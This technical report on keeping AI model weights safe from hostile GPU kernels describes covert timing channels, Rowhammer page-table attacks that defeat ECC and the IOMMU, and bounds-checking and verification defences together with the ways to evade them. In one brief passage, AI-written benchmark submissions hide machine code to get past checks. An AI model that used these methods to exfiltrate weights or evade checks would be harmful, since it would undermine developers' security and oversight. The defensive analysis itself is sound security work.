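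For the barrier channel, Gu and colleagues report capacity, which allows for errors. If the sender transmits R bits per second and the receiver gets a fraction e of them wrong, the capacity is

R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With no errors, H(e) is 0 and the capacity equals the raw rate. If half the bits are wrong, H(e) is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver would do as well by guessing. For example, a hypothetical channel running at 2 kbit/s with 5% errors has an H(e) of about 0.29 and a capacity of about 1.4 kbit/s. The highest capacity they measured on the H100 was 1.57 kbit/s. It fell to between 0.77 and 1.30 kbit/s when one or two other programs on the card were launching kernels.

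| Channel and conditions | Rate | Time to send 30 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers, H100, busiest card tested | 0.77 kbit/s | 9.9 years |
| Barriers, H100, no other programs | 1.57 kbit/s | 4.8 years |
| TLB, A30, fastest setting with no errors | 18.04 kbit/s | 154 days |
| TLB, A100 in the cloud, sender's instance training | 25.42 kbit/s | 109 days |
| TLB, A30, fastest setting | 31.47 kbit/s | 88 days |

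A kernel in the model's own process could read the same weights in about 9 milliseconds.

The 88-day estimate is optimistic for a thief. Zhang and colleagues sent their data in 1 KB blocks, and an error rate of 0.21% means about 17 errors in each block. Many occurred because the receiver miscounted long runs of the same bit, and a lost or extra bit shifts everything after it in the block. An error-correcting code could repair the damage but would slow the transfer, so the real time on that card is probably between 88 and 154 days. Even the error-free setting was tested on only about 655,000 bits, and the model is some 366,000 times as long.

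The sender would have to keep running that whole time. If the developer updated the model during the copying, the thief would end up with parts of different versions. Copying the whole model this way is hardly practical on an H100, where NVIDIA considers the TLB problem mitigated and the barrier channel is the fastest that either study measured.

These channels are fast enough to leak smaller secrets. A 256-bit decryption key would take about 0.16 seconds to send over the barrier channel at its best rate, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt them. A 50 MB file of fine-tuning changes, which adapt a public model to a company's purposes, would take about three days over the same channel, or just over six hours over the TLB channel at its error-free rate. Operators who rely on the channels' slowness to protect large files should therefore keep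 keys out of any process that loads outside code.

Later attacks may be faster, but to reach 1 Mbit/s they would need to be about 32 times as fast as the best TLB result and more than 600 times as fast as the barrier result.

### Models too large for one instance

MIG can separate a model from research kernels only if the weights fit in one GPU instance with room for intermediate results. The example model uses one byte per weight, so it just fits in part of an 80 GB card. In bf16, it would take up 60 GB, and only the 7g.80gb instance, which uses the whole card, could hold it.

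Newer GPUs have more memory. According to NVIDIA, an administrator could split a GB200 into two instances of 93 GB, four of 46 GB or seven of 23 GB. The bf16 version would fit in one 93 GB instance. A one-terabyte model, the scale RAND gives for frontier models, would need at least 11 such instances for its weights alone, spread over six GPUs.

Those GPUs would have to exchange data constantly, which MIG restricts. NVIDIA supports peer access only between instances on the same GPU. It does not support using MIG with NCCL, the library that most AI software uses to combine results from many GPUs. *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, part of the documentation for the RAPIDS data-science libraries, describes NVLink and NVSwitch, the fast connections between NVIDIA GPUs, as completely unavailable under MIG. Running the instances in virtual machines doesn't help, since NVIDIA's *Peer-To-Peer (P2P) CUDA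 Transfers* excludes virtual GPUs based on MIG.

The restriction matters most for tensor parallelism, a common way to run large models in which each GPU holds part of every layer. The GPUs must combine their partial results many times per pass through the model. AWS tells customers that tensor-parallel training across several GPUs requires whole GPUs instead of MIG instances.

A slower way around this is GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA still supports under MIG and which lets a network card move data directly into and out of a GPU instance's memory. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *A100 MIG inter-instance communication* says distributed training could use this, but all the traffic would have to leave the GPU and cross the network. It recommends using a larger instance or turning MIG off.

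A developer that trains or serves a large model across several GPUs will therefore usually have MIG switched off. The developer would have to keep research kernels away from the weights by running them in separate processes or on different GPUs.

A researcher could still use MIG to develop kernels by working in a separate instance on matrices of random numbers with the same shapes as the model's layers, since a kernel's speed usually depends much more on the shapes than on the values. The timings would be approximate because a 3g.40gb instance has three-sevenths of the compute units and half the memory bandwidth, so the fastest settings there may not be the fastest on a whole GPU. MIG also doesn't protect the weights once the finished kernel runs in the model's process.

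## Memory-fault attacks that rewrite GPU page tables

The timing channels between MIG instances are slow because neither program reads the other's memory. A kernel can get much more data by changing the page table that blocks its access to other programs' memory. Between July 2025 and August 2026, three research teams published five attacks that exploit a physical weakness in GPU memory. In four of them, a kernel gains read access to every page in device memory.

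### One changed bit

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Activating a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. The memory compensates by refreshing every row at regular intervals. GDDR6, the type on many workstation and consumer cards, does this every 32 milliseconds. If a program activates the same rows often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. On the vulnerable cards that Hu, Brown and colleagues tested in *GDDRHammer*, a weak cell typically flipped after about 11,000 activations.

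The kernel reads only its own memory, so a bounds check would not detect the attack. The damage depends on what the neighbouring DRAM row holds, which can include page tables because the GPU stores them in the same DRAM as other data.

In the earlier example, the model's first layer was in physical page 7,000, and the researcher's page table had no entry for that page. Suppose the table does have an entry for page 2,904, which belongs to the researcher. In binary, the two page numbers differ in one digit:

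2,904 = 0101101011000
7,000 = 1101101011000

If a fault turns the first 0 into a 1, the researcher's address maps to the model's page. The entry is still valid, so the GPU raises no error, and ordinary loads can read up to 2 MB of the layer. The model keeps working normally because its own page table has not changed. Of the 379 flips that Hu and colleagues counted on one card, 347 turned a 0 into a 1, as this example requires.

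A single redirected entry exposes only one page, so the published attacks point the corrupted entry at a page that holds part of the attacker's own page table. The attacker's kernel can then write new entries with ordinary stores and map any page. It would need about 14,300 entries to map the whole 30 GB model, and could then read the weights as fast as the model's own kernels do.

Page-table entries also record whether a page is in GPU or CPU memory. A kernel that changes this field can try to reach CPU memory too.

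### Five attacks from 2025 and 2026

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto published the first attack, *GPUHammer* (2025). They flipped eight bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and cut a model's accuracy by up to 80% by flipping bits in its weights. The attack sabotaged the model, as overwriting weights did in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but gave the attacker no way to read any data.

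Three attacks on page tables followed in April 2026. Hu and colleagues presented GDDRHammer, and another team presented the attack that Wan describes in *GeForge*. The third came out on 3 April, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, which came from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer. In August, the same group's *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that works with error correction on.

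| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB, RTX A6000 | Access gained | Does error correction stop it? | Does an IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | None; damaged weights | Yes | Not relevant |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | All GPU and CPU memory | Yes | Only the access to CPU memory |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | All GPU and CPU memory; root | Yes | Only the access to CPU memory |
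| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | All GPU memory; root | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | All GPU memory; root | No, on the A6000 | Only one of two routes to root |

Root means full control of the machine. The flip counts come from a comparison by Lin, Qu and colleagues, who took the older figures from the earlier papers. All were measured with error correction off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives GeForge totals of 202 flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

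The teams did not all use the same physical card, and bit-flip rates vary widely among cards of the same model. Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000s and found flips on 16, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per GB. That 17-fold spread is larger than the gap between GPUHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, so their order in the table is not a reliable ranking of the attacks. GPUThor's count is about 150 times GDDRHammer's, too large a difference to be due to a weak card.

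### Reading weights from another process

GPUBreach most closely matches the case where the weights and the research kernel are in separate processes. The attacker and the victim took turns on one RTX A6000, each with its own page table. The attacker ran a program without special privileges and gained read and write access to all of the card's memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues report that they used this access to leak a language model's weights. They also stole secret keys from cuPQC, an NVIDIA encryption library that keeps its keys in device memory while it runs.

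With the same access, they changed one branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic. This reduced the accuracy of PyTorch models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so an operator who checked only the weights would not have detected the attack.

Hu and colleagues targeted CPU memory. Over 100 trials, their attack took an average of 63.2 seconds to flip the chosen bit and reach a secret in another process, not counting the earlier search for a suitable flip. In the demonstration, the victim process printed the secret's address to make the result easy to check. A real attacker would have to search memory for recognisable data, which is possible with full read access.

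A bit flip is useful only if it hits the right part of a page-table entry. About 9% of the flips that Hu and colleagues observed met their conditions, so the search was slow when flips were rare. On an A6000 without error correction, Lin, Qu and colleagues needed 21.9 hours for a complete attack with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with their own.

All of the page-table attacks need CPU code as well as a kernel, because the attacker has to influence where the driver puts page tables. An organisation could remove that influence by accepting only compiled kernels from its researchers and allocating all the memory itself, but none of the papers tested such a system. A kernel could still flip bits at random, which might damage the weights or crash the model.

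### What an IOMMU protects

The IOMMU restricts which parts of CPU memory a device can reach. Wan lists CPU memory access as possible only without an IOMMU, and GDDRHammer has the same limit. Schneier on Security notes that BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default.

An IOMMU does not protect weights in device memory, because the GPU does not go through it to read its own DRAM. Enabling the IOMMU would stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from taking over the host, but a kernel using either attack could still read another process's model on the same GPU.

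GPUBreach also takes over the host. The GPU has to be able to write to some of the driver's data in CPU memory, and the IOMMU permits those writes. Lin, Yan and colleagues corrupted that data and combined this with "newly discovered memory-safety bugs" in NVIDIA's driver to get a root shell, according to their summary quoted in BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. NVIDIA could prevent this host takeover by fixing the bugs, as with the other driver flaws described earlier, but that would not stop the GPU kernel from reading device memory.

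### How GPUThor defeats error correction

Error correction (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. Lin, Qu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that these cards use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The GPU can then correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block, and detect but not correct two. Three wrong bits can look like one, in which case the GPU wrongly flips a fourth bit and continues.

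An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same block. If n flips land at random among N blocks, the expected number of pairs is roughly

n² ÷ 2N.

Each team searched four memory banks on the A6000, which together hold half a gigabyte, or about 33.6 million blocks. The expected number of pairs of flips in the same block is 0.002 for GDDRHammer's 379 flips and about 49 for GPUThor's 57,244. Lin, Qu and colleagues found 53. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes about 150 times as many flips produces about 23,000 times as many pairs. This is why error correction could stop the first four attacks but not the fifth.

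These counts come from tests with error correction off. Across all four card models, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips, with most of the doubles and both triples on the A5000. They could turn error correction on only for the A6000, which they owned, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not offer the setting. With it on, four banks on the A6000 produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake.

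The wrongly corrected error was more useful to an attacker because the program kept running with a corrupted page-table entry. Lin, Qu and colleagues then got root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The evidence for this route is one error on one card, although they searched only about 1% of the card's memory.

The attack can succeed even after an error is detected, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all work on the GPU, and kernels can use the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places suitable for the attack. With the IOMMU off, the final steps to gain root privileges took less than a millisecond, and the attacker kept those privileges after the GPU crashed.

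Ten milliseconds is too short to steal the example model directly. An H100 needs about 9 milliseconds just to read 30 GB, and the A6000's memory is several times slower. The data would also have to leave the card. The crash also takes the model out of service, but an attacker with root can wait until the operator reloads it and then copy the weights from the process or from disk.

In this test, Lin, Qu and colleagues assumed the attacker was the GPU's only user, so they did not show a kernel stealing another user's weights with error correction on. Their preparation took four days, compared with less than a minute of searching when error correction was off, and the attack itself took under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gained root on all four GPU models with error correction on, but Lin, Qu and colleagues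 demonstrated this only on the A6000.

Merely disrupting a service is easier. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card flagged itself as eligible for replacement.

### Cards with high-bandwidth memory

Large AI developers mostly keep their weights on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips close to the processor. None of the five successful attacks ran on such a card. Lin, Yan and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

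The table shows which cards had flips in the 2026 tests, which resisted, and which GPUThor did not cover:

| Cards | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| A10, laptop RTX 3080, RTX 4090, L4, L40, several Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 or GDDR6X | Tested; no flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | Tested; no flips |
| A100, H100, Blackwell data-centre cards | HBM2 or later | Not in GPUThor's tests |

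The A30 is the most informative of these for frontier weights because it uses the same chip design as the A100. Lin, Qu and colleagues ran GPUThor on 1 GB of its memory at every intensity they had and got no bit flips. The same amount of memory on the least vulnerable of their four workstation models would have produced about 73,000, so the A30 clearly resisted this attack. But they developed the attack for a particular kind of GDDR6, and they say that cards without flips may need a more sophisticated attack or may not be vulnerable at all.

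Hu and colleagues cite a study that produced Rowhammer bit flips in HBM2, so HBM is not inherently immune. On a GPU, the obstacle could be the memory's built-in defence, which refreshes rows next to heavily used ones and can differ between products. Researchers have defeated such defences before, including on the A6000.

A card can also be related to a vulnerable one without being vulnerable itself. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 showed no bit flips, although they belong to the same chip family as the four cards vulnerable to GPUThor. Hu and colleagues also found no flips in any of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards they tested, although Sims names the Ada generation as affected in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

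For the newest cards, there are arguments but no experimental results. Lin, Qu and colleagues point out that the A100 and later server cards can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so that other users' jobs survive. These cards still correct one error and detect two, so a triple flip could go undetected, as it did on the A6000. Some Blackwell cards can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures, which the researchers expect to slow the attack but not prevent it. HBM3 adds another layer of error correction inside the memory chips, but Rowhammer has defeated a similar layer in DDR5, an ordinary CPU memory.

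All of these arguments depend on an attacker being able to flip bits on the card, and GPUThor did not flip any on an HBM card. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* nevertheless describes the attack as workable on the A100. NVIDIA has not ruled it out. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may all be affected, which would include the H100.

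MIG might limit the damage on HBM cards, but Lin, Yan and colleagues did not examine it. If each instance has its own memory controllers, as NVIDIA says, a kernel should have trouble disturbing rows in another instance's memory. An attacker might still corrupt a page table in their own instance. A direct test is needed to show whether the GPU would then refuse an entry that pointed outside the instance.

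Frontier developers may still have workstation cards in researchers' desktops or in small servers, and the 30 GB example model fits on an RTX A6000. A smaller or compressed version of a secret model would be exposed there even if the full model stayed on H100s. If the same machine held a password for the main weight storage, an attacker with root could take the password too.

### NVIDIA's advice and the researchers' replies

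After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable error correction, and it repeated that advice when Hu and colleagues reported GDDRHammer. Their paper argues that error correction is only a stopgap, because attackers had already beaten it on CPUs. GPUThor has since shown that it can be beaten on at least one GPU too.

Many users had not followed the advice anyway. These cards come with error correction turned off, and enabling it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on rented A6000 and A4000 cards. Turning it on is still worthwhile because it lengthened GPUThor's preparation on the A6000 from under a minute to four days.

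The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August, four days before the paper appeared. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA recommends error correction together with an IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted workloads. The first two measures would stop the route that uses detected errors from reaching root, but not the route that uses a wrongly corrected error.

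Monitoring may catch an attacker during the days of preparation, because corrected errors are normally rare and GPUThor causes a great many. Lin, Qu and colleagues describe two gaps in this monitoring. The GPU retires damaged rows only after errors it has detected, so an error it corrects wrongly does not lead to retirement. The counter of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising, so an alarm for any sudden increase would work better than one for a high total.

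Restricting untrusted workloads is the most dependable measure on NVIDIA's list, because an attacker must run code on a GPU to hammer its memory. But it also rules out running research kernels on a GPU that holds valuable weights, which process separation was meant to make safe.

The researchers want changes to the hardware. Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes, counters that track how often each memory row is activated, and integrity checks that would detect altered data. Hu and colleagues also propose keeping page tables physically separate from memory that users control, or making their location unpredictable. The driver decides where page tables go, so NVIDIA could presumably do either through a driver update for existing cards. The gap between page tables and user memory would have to be wide, since some bit flips on the A6000 appeared as many as 15 rows from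 the row that caused them.

TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that, as of 7 September 2026, no patch was available for GPUThor and it was not listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. The code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and The Next Web reports that GPUThor's will be released on 15 November.

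## Methods for checking a kernel's memory accesses

An organisation that has to run research kernels on a GPU holding valuable weights could check every memory access the kernels make. CUDA leaves such checks to the kernel's author, but researchers have tried to add them by rewriting kernels before they run, changing the hardware, or analysing the code in advance. These checks might stop a kernel from adding a number to an address and reading the next tensor, but they would not stop a Rowhammer attack, which reads only the attacker's own memory.

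### Guardian's manager and partitions

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs programs from different users at the same time in a single CUDA context. This would normally be the least safe way to share a GPU, because all the kernels use one page table. Guardian compensates by preventing the programs from accessing the GPU directly and by rewriting their kernels.

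Guardian replaces NVIDIA's CUDA libraries with one that offers the same functions and forwards every GPU call to a separate manager process. Each program runs in its own CPU process, but only the manager has a GPU context. The manager gives each program one contiguous partition of device memory and serves all of that program's allocations from it. When a program asks to copy data to or from the GPU, the manager first checks that the GPU addresses are in the program's partition.

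Kernels need a different method because they compute addresses as they run. Before the programs start, a patching tool extracts the PTX from each program and its libraries and inserts a check before every load and store. It also checks jumps that pick their destination from a table. The tool doesn't need source code, so it can also patch NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which contain PTX. In PyTorch, it found about 28,000 kernels with 2.1 million loads and 860,000 stores.

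With this design, an organisation could put a model in one partition and a research kernel in another. It could also build the patching tool into the arrangement described earlier, in which researchers submit only GPU code and the organisation's own program launches it.

### One checked load

Guardian's lowest-overhead check works on the digits of an address. It requires each partition's size to be a power of two and its starting address to be a multiple of that size. In an example from Pavlidakis and colleagues, a 16 MB partition runs from 7fa2d0000000 to 7fa2d0ffffff in hexadecimal, so all its addresses share the first six digits and differ only in the last six.

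Suppose this partition belongs to a researcher, and the one just below it, from 7fa2cf000000 to 7fa2cfffffff, holds part of a model.

1. The manager launches the researcher's kernel with two extra arguments: the partition's starting address, 7fa2d0000000, and a mask, 000000ffffff.
2. The kernel computes the address 7fa2cf001200, which is in the model's partition.
3. An added AND instruction combines the address with the mask and keeps only the last six digits, 001200.
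4. An added OR instruction puts the first six digits of the researcher's partition in front, which gives 7fa2d0001200.
5. The load reads from that address and returns the researcher's own data.

Masking doesn't change an address that is already in the partition, so a kernel that accesses only its own partition produces the same results as before. Some load instructions add a fixed offset to the address. For these, the patched code adds the offset before applying the mask, since the offset could otherwise put the access outside the partition.

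The check redirects a bad address without reporting it, so a faulty research kernel can't crash the model, as it could under MPS. But a kernel that probes for weights no longer causes a fault that the operator could find in a log.

### Three kinds of check and their cost

Guardian can also use a conditional check, which compares the address with both ends of the partition, or a modulo operation. Like the mask, the modulo operation wraps addresses around, but it works with partitions of any size.

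| Check | Address outside the partition | Partition size | Added cycles per access | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Detected; the kernel can stop | Any | 80 | About 1.7 times normal |
| Modulo | Redirected | Any | 28 | 29% longer |
| Mask | Redirected | Power of two | 8 | 9% longer |

Eight extra cycles make little difference to a load from DRAM, which takes 220 to 350 cycles, but they matter more when the data is in the cache nearest the thread, where a load takes only 28 cycles.

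The 9% average comes from tests with PyTorch and an older framework, Caffe. Pavlidakis and colleagues ran image-recognition networks such as ResNet-50 and AlexNet, mostly on an RTX A4000. Part of the slowdown came from forwarding calls to the manager. For the PyTorch networks, forwarding added 5.5% and the checks added another 7.6%. When several programs shared the GPU, Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS but faster than letting the programs take turns. None of the tests used a large language model.

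The mask can also waste memory. The example 30 GB model fits in a 32 GB partition, which leaves room on an 80 GB card for a second partition of the same size. A 40 GB model would need a 64 GB partition, leaving at most 16 GB for everyone else.

### Kernels supplied as machine code

The patching tool rewrites PTX, so it can't patch a kernel distributed only as machine code. Pavlidakis and colleagues claim complete coverage on the grounds that NVIDIA's compiler always includes PTX in its output, but a developer can tell the compiler to leave it out. Such a kernel should fail to run, because the manager launches only kernels it has a patched version of.

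That is the safe result, but it requires researchers to supply PTX or source code. It would also catch a trick NVIDIA's benchmark designers found in some AI-written submissions, which unpacked hidden machine code at runtime. Triton is harder to support because it generates PTX at runtime, while Guardian patches kernels beforehand. An operator would have to run each new Triton kernel through the patching tool before the manager loaded it.

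In Pavlidakis and colleagues' system, the manager launches the original kernel instead of the patched one when a program is running alone, to save time. An operator with valuable weights should turn this off, because a model waiting for requests might not count as running even though its weights are still in memory.

### Ways around the patch

The security case for Guardian rests on reasoning about possible attacks rather than testing them. One possible attack starts on the CPU. Guardian removes NVIDIA's libraries from where programs normally look for them, but a hostile program could bring its own copy and contact the driver directly. It would then get a separate context, whose page table does not map the manager's memory. If the driver had no exploitable flaw, the weights would be as safe as they are from any other process on the GPU. The operator could also block this direct contact by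 denying research processes access to the GPU's device files.

An attacker might also avoid the checks by overwriting a return address. Guo and colleagues did this in local memory and made the GPU run the contents of a data array as code. The patching tool never processes code that arrives as data, so that code's loads would be unchecked. Guardian's threat model covers jumps through tables but does not mention return addresses. Nobody has shown that this attack works against a patched kernel, but an operator should test it before relying on the patch.

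Guardian also does not restrict memory accesses within a partition, so a researcher's kernel that runs in the model's partition can read every tensor there. The current version leaves some kinds of memory unprotected, including the unified memory that the driver moves between the CPU and GPU.

### Checks in hardware

A hardware check would apply to every instruction, wherever the code came from. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in response to Guo and colleagues' finding that a thread can reach another thread's private local memory through a second address.

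CAMI adds the owning thread's number to each page-table entry, along with a flag that turns on ownership checking. When a thread issues a load or store, the hardware attaches the thread's number to the request. The memory-management unit translates the address as usual, then compares that number with the owner's. If they differ, it blocks the access and stops the group of threads that made it.

Lan and colleagues tested CAMI in GPGPU-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, which they set up to resemble a Volta card. They wrote three attacks in which one thread changed another's variable, read its secret or overwrote its return address. CAMI blocked all three attacks, which succeeded without it. It slowed eight benchmark programs by 1.3% on average and 4.7% at worst.

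CAMI's design would not protect model weights, which are in global memory. CAMI leaves the flag off there because all threads are supposed to have access, so a kernel could read every weight in the context without triggering a comparison.

A real chip would also need small pages for local memory, because each page can have only one owner. The simulated card has 80 compute units, and a Volta compute unit can hold 2,048 threads. Giving each of those 163,840 threads its own 2 MB page would take about 340 GB.

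Pavlidakis and colleagues describe two other hardware proposals that do cover global memory. MASK uses the GPU's translation cache to record which memory each group of threads may use, and GPUShield adds a unit to check addresses. Both need new hardware, so an operator can't add them to existing cards.

### Bounds smaller than an allocation

PyTorch puts many tensors in one CUDA allocation, so a bounds checker that tracks only where each allocation begins and ends will not detect a kernel crossing from one tensor to another within the same allocation.

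*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds a bias, a short array of trained numbers, to a layer's results. To save time, each thread loads eight bias values at once. If the bias has only one value, the load also returns the seven numbers after it in memory. If the array is part of a larger allocation, most checking tools report no error.

The same paper compares tools on 56 small programs with deliberate memory errors. Sixteen of the errors are out-of-bounds accesses to heap objects, the category closest to a stray read of a weight tensor.

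| Tool | Type | Heap errors found, of 16 | All errors found, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | NVIDIA's standard run-time checker | 4 | 20 |
| GPUShield | Proposed hardware | 8 | 24 |
| cuCatch | Run-time debugging tool | 8 | 40 |
| KernelArmor | Analysis before the kernel runs | 16 | 56 |

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, Compute Sanitizer missed accesses that jumped well past the end of an array, and cuCatch missed those that stayed inside an allocation. Someone trying to steal weights could use either kind of access if they knew the memory layout. KernelArmor's developers measured its perfect score themselves on a small set of programs, and took the GPUShield figures from an earlier paper.

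### Searching for memory bugs

Analysing a kernel before it runs adds nothing to its running time. *Model2Kernel* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic execution to kernels for running language models. This technique treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any values would cause an error.

A kernel may be safe with one model but not with another, so Model2Kernel examines how the model uses each kernel. It does this by running the model's Python code with fake kernels that only record the sizes and types of their inputs. It creates tensors of the right shape but doesn't load the weights, so an organisation could check kernels on a machine that has neither weights nor a GPU.

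In one example, a kernel from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, handles 7,168 numbers per token in groups of eight, or 896 groups. It computes a position by multiplying the token's number by 896 and stores the result as a 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. With 18 prompts of 128,000 tokens each, the positions reach about

18 × 128,000 × 896 = 2,064,384,000,

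which fits. With 19 prompts they reach about 2,179,072,000, which does not. The number wraps round to a negative value, and the kernel accesses memory outside the tensor.

He and colleagues ran Model2Kernel on 173 kernels used by 120 models and found 353 previously unknown bugs, with nine false positives. Integer overflows like this one accounted for 328 of the bugs, and out-of-bounds accesses for the other 25. They also studied 20 memory bugs that vLLM's developers had already fixed, of which Model2Kernel detected 15. Users had reported 13 of the 20 from live systems, while tests had caught six and code review one.

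These results show that memory errors are common in widely used kernels and that ordinary review catches few of them. Some of these errors depend on the number and length of prompts, which outside users control. The remote attacker in Guo and colleagues' experiments would need a bug that outsiders can trigger, but it is much easier to cause an overflow that crashes a server than one that steals data.

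Model2Kernel assumes that address arithmetic never leads from one tensor to another, because the author of an ordinary kernel can't predict where tensors will be in memory, but a hostile researcher may be able to find out. The tool might still catch a kernel that reads the weights this way, since it ties each address to the tensor it came from and checks it against that tensor's bounds. A clean result doesn't prove that a kernel is safe, because the tool stops after an hour per kernel and analyses some loops only once, and a hostile author could design a kernel around those limits.

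### Three properties a proof can establish

A formal verifier tries to prove that a kernel has a given property for every input and every order in which its threads might run. The proof is valid only for that property and under the verifier's assumptions.

| Property | What the proof establishes | A theft it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every access stays in memory the kernel has permission to use | Copying weights that the kernel has permission to read |
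| Freedom from data races | Threads never access the same location in an undefined order if at least one of them writes to it | Reading weights that no thread is changing |
| Functional equivalence | The output matches that of a reference program | Copying weights to memory outside the output |

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads a kernel's PTX and works on one set of tensor sizes at a time. The tool proves functional equivalence and freedom from data races. It also proves that threads wait for one another correctly and that no thread uses a temporary resource after the kernel has released it. It assumes that accesses to different allocations never overlap and does not prove that accesses stay in bounds, so an operator would need another tool to check bounds.

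Wu and colleagues checked 189 combinations of kernel and input size from 12 libraries and compilers. They verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. Most of the remaining 20 had branches or loops that depended on the data, which their tool doesn't support. One flagged kernel, from the library FlashMLA, had passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers added a short delay at one point in the kernel, it gave wrong answers in 637 of the tests.

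KernelArmor proves memory safety and freedom from data races. A language model writes a contract for each kernel, stating what memory the kernel may use and what must be true of its inputs. An established verifier, VerCors, then checks the kernel against the contract. If the proof fails, the language model revises the contract and tries again. A separate check confirms that the language model has only added comments to the kernel.

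Chatterjee and colleagues tested 740 kernel programs. They proved 84 safe, found potential bugs in 582, and got inconclusive results for the other 74. Many of the bugs occur only with enormous inputs. One appears when two dimensions of a tensor are 65,536 and 32,768, whose product is one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. An operator who required proof of safety would have to reject almost nine-tenths of these programs, including many that would never cause a problem in practice.

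Requiring kernels to pass verification looks more realistic if the kernel's author has the verifier from the start. Chatterjee and colleagues had an AI agent optimise 11 operations, seven times each, and accepted only kernels that KernelArmor could verify. All 77 runs produced such a kernel, and on average these kernels were 1% slower than those from 77 runs without the restriction. Only 12 of the unrestricted runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could verify. Each check took about 12 minutes.

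If the kernel's author is hostile, the operator has to decide what the contract allows. KernelArmor infers permissions partly from the CPU code that launches the kernel, which the researcher may have written. If that code passes the weights as an argument, the contract may give the kernel permission to read them. The operator must also compile the checked code, or sign the compiled result, so that nobody can substitute another kernel afterwards.

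### Comparison with a trusted run

Another approach is to watch for unusual behaviour while the kernel runs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) records the GPU's performance counters during a trusted run and compares later runs with that record. These counters track events such as instructions and memory accesses.

| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% |
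| Skipping part of a model | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs | 100% | 4% |

These are averages over several benchmark programs. At a 4% false-alarm rate, an operator who checked 1,000 honest runs a day would have to investigate about 40 of them. Almusaddar and colleagues also propose a version built into the GPU, with an average slowdown of 4.6%.

The method suits a finished model that runs the same kernels every day. A new research kernel has no trusted run to compare it with. If the operator uses its first run as the baseline and the kernel already steals weights, the theft becomes part of the normal pattern. Giving software access to the performance counters also creates a risk that other programs will use them to spy on the model.

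### Kernels that need the weights as input

All of these checks work best on a kernel that doesn't need to read the weights, because the operator can put the weights outside the kernel's partition or leave them out of its contract. But a kernel that multiplies by a layer's weights has to read them, as does an attention kernel that includes the layer's matrix multiplications. The operator can run such a kernel only by giving it permission to read those weights.

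The vLLM kernel in He and colleagues' example would need little change to leak model weights. Its arguments include a layer's normalisation weights and two arrays that it reads and then overwrites with results. There are 7,168 weights, and each token's row in the arrays has 7,168 numbers, so a hostile version could copy all the weights into one row. Every read and write would be inside a tensor the kernel is supposed to use, so neither software nor hardware bounds checks would detect the copying. A proof of memory safety or freedom from data races could also succeed.

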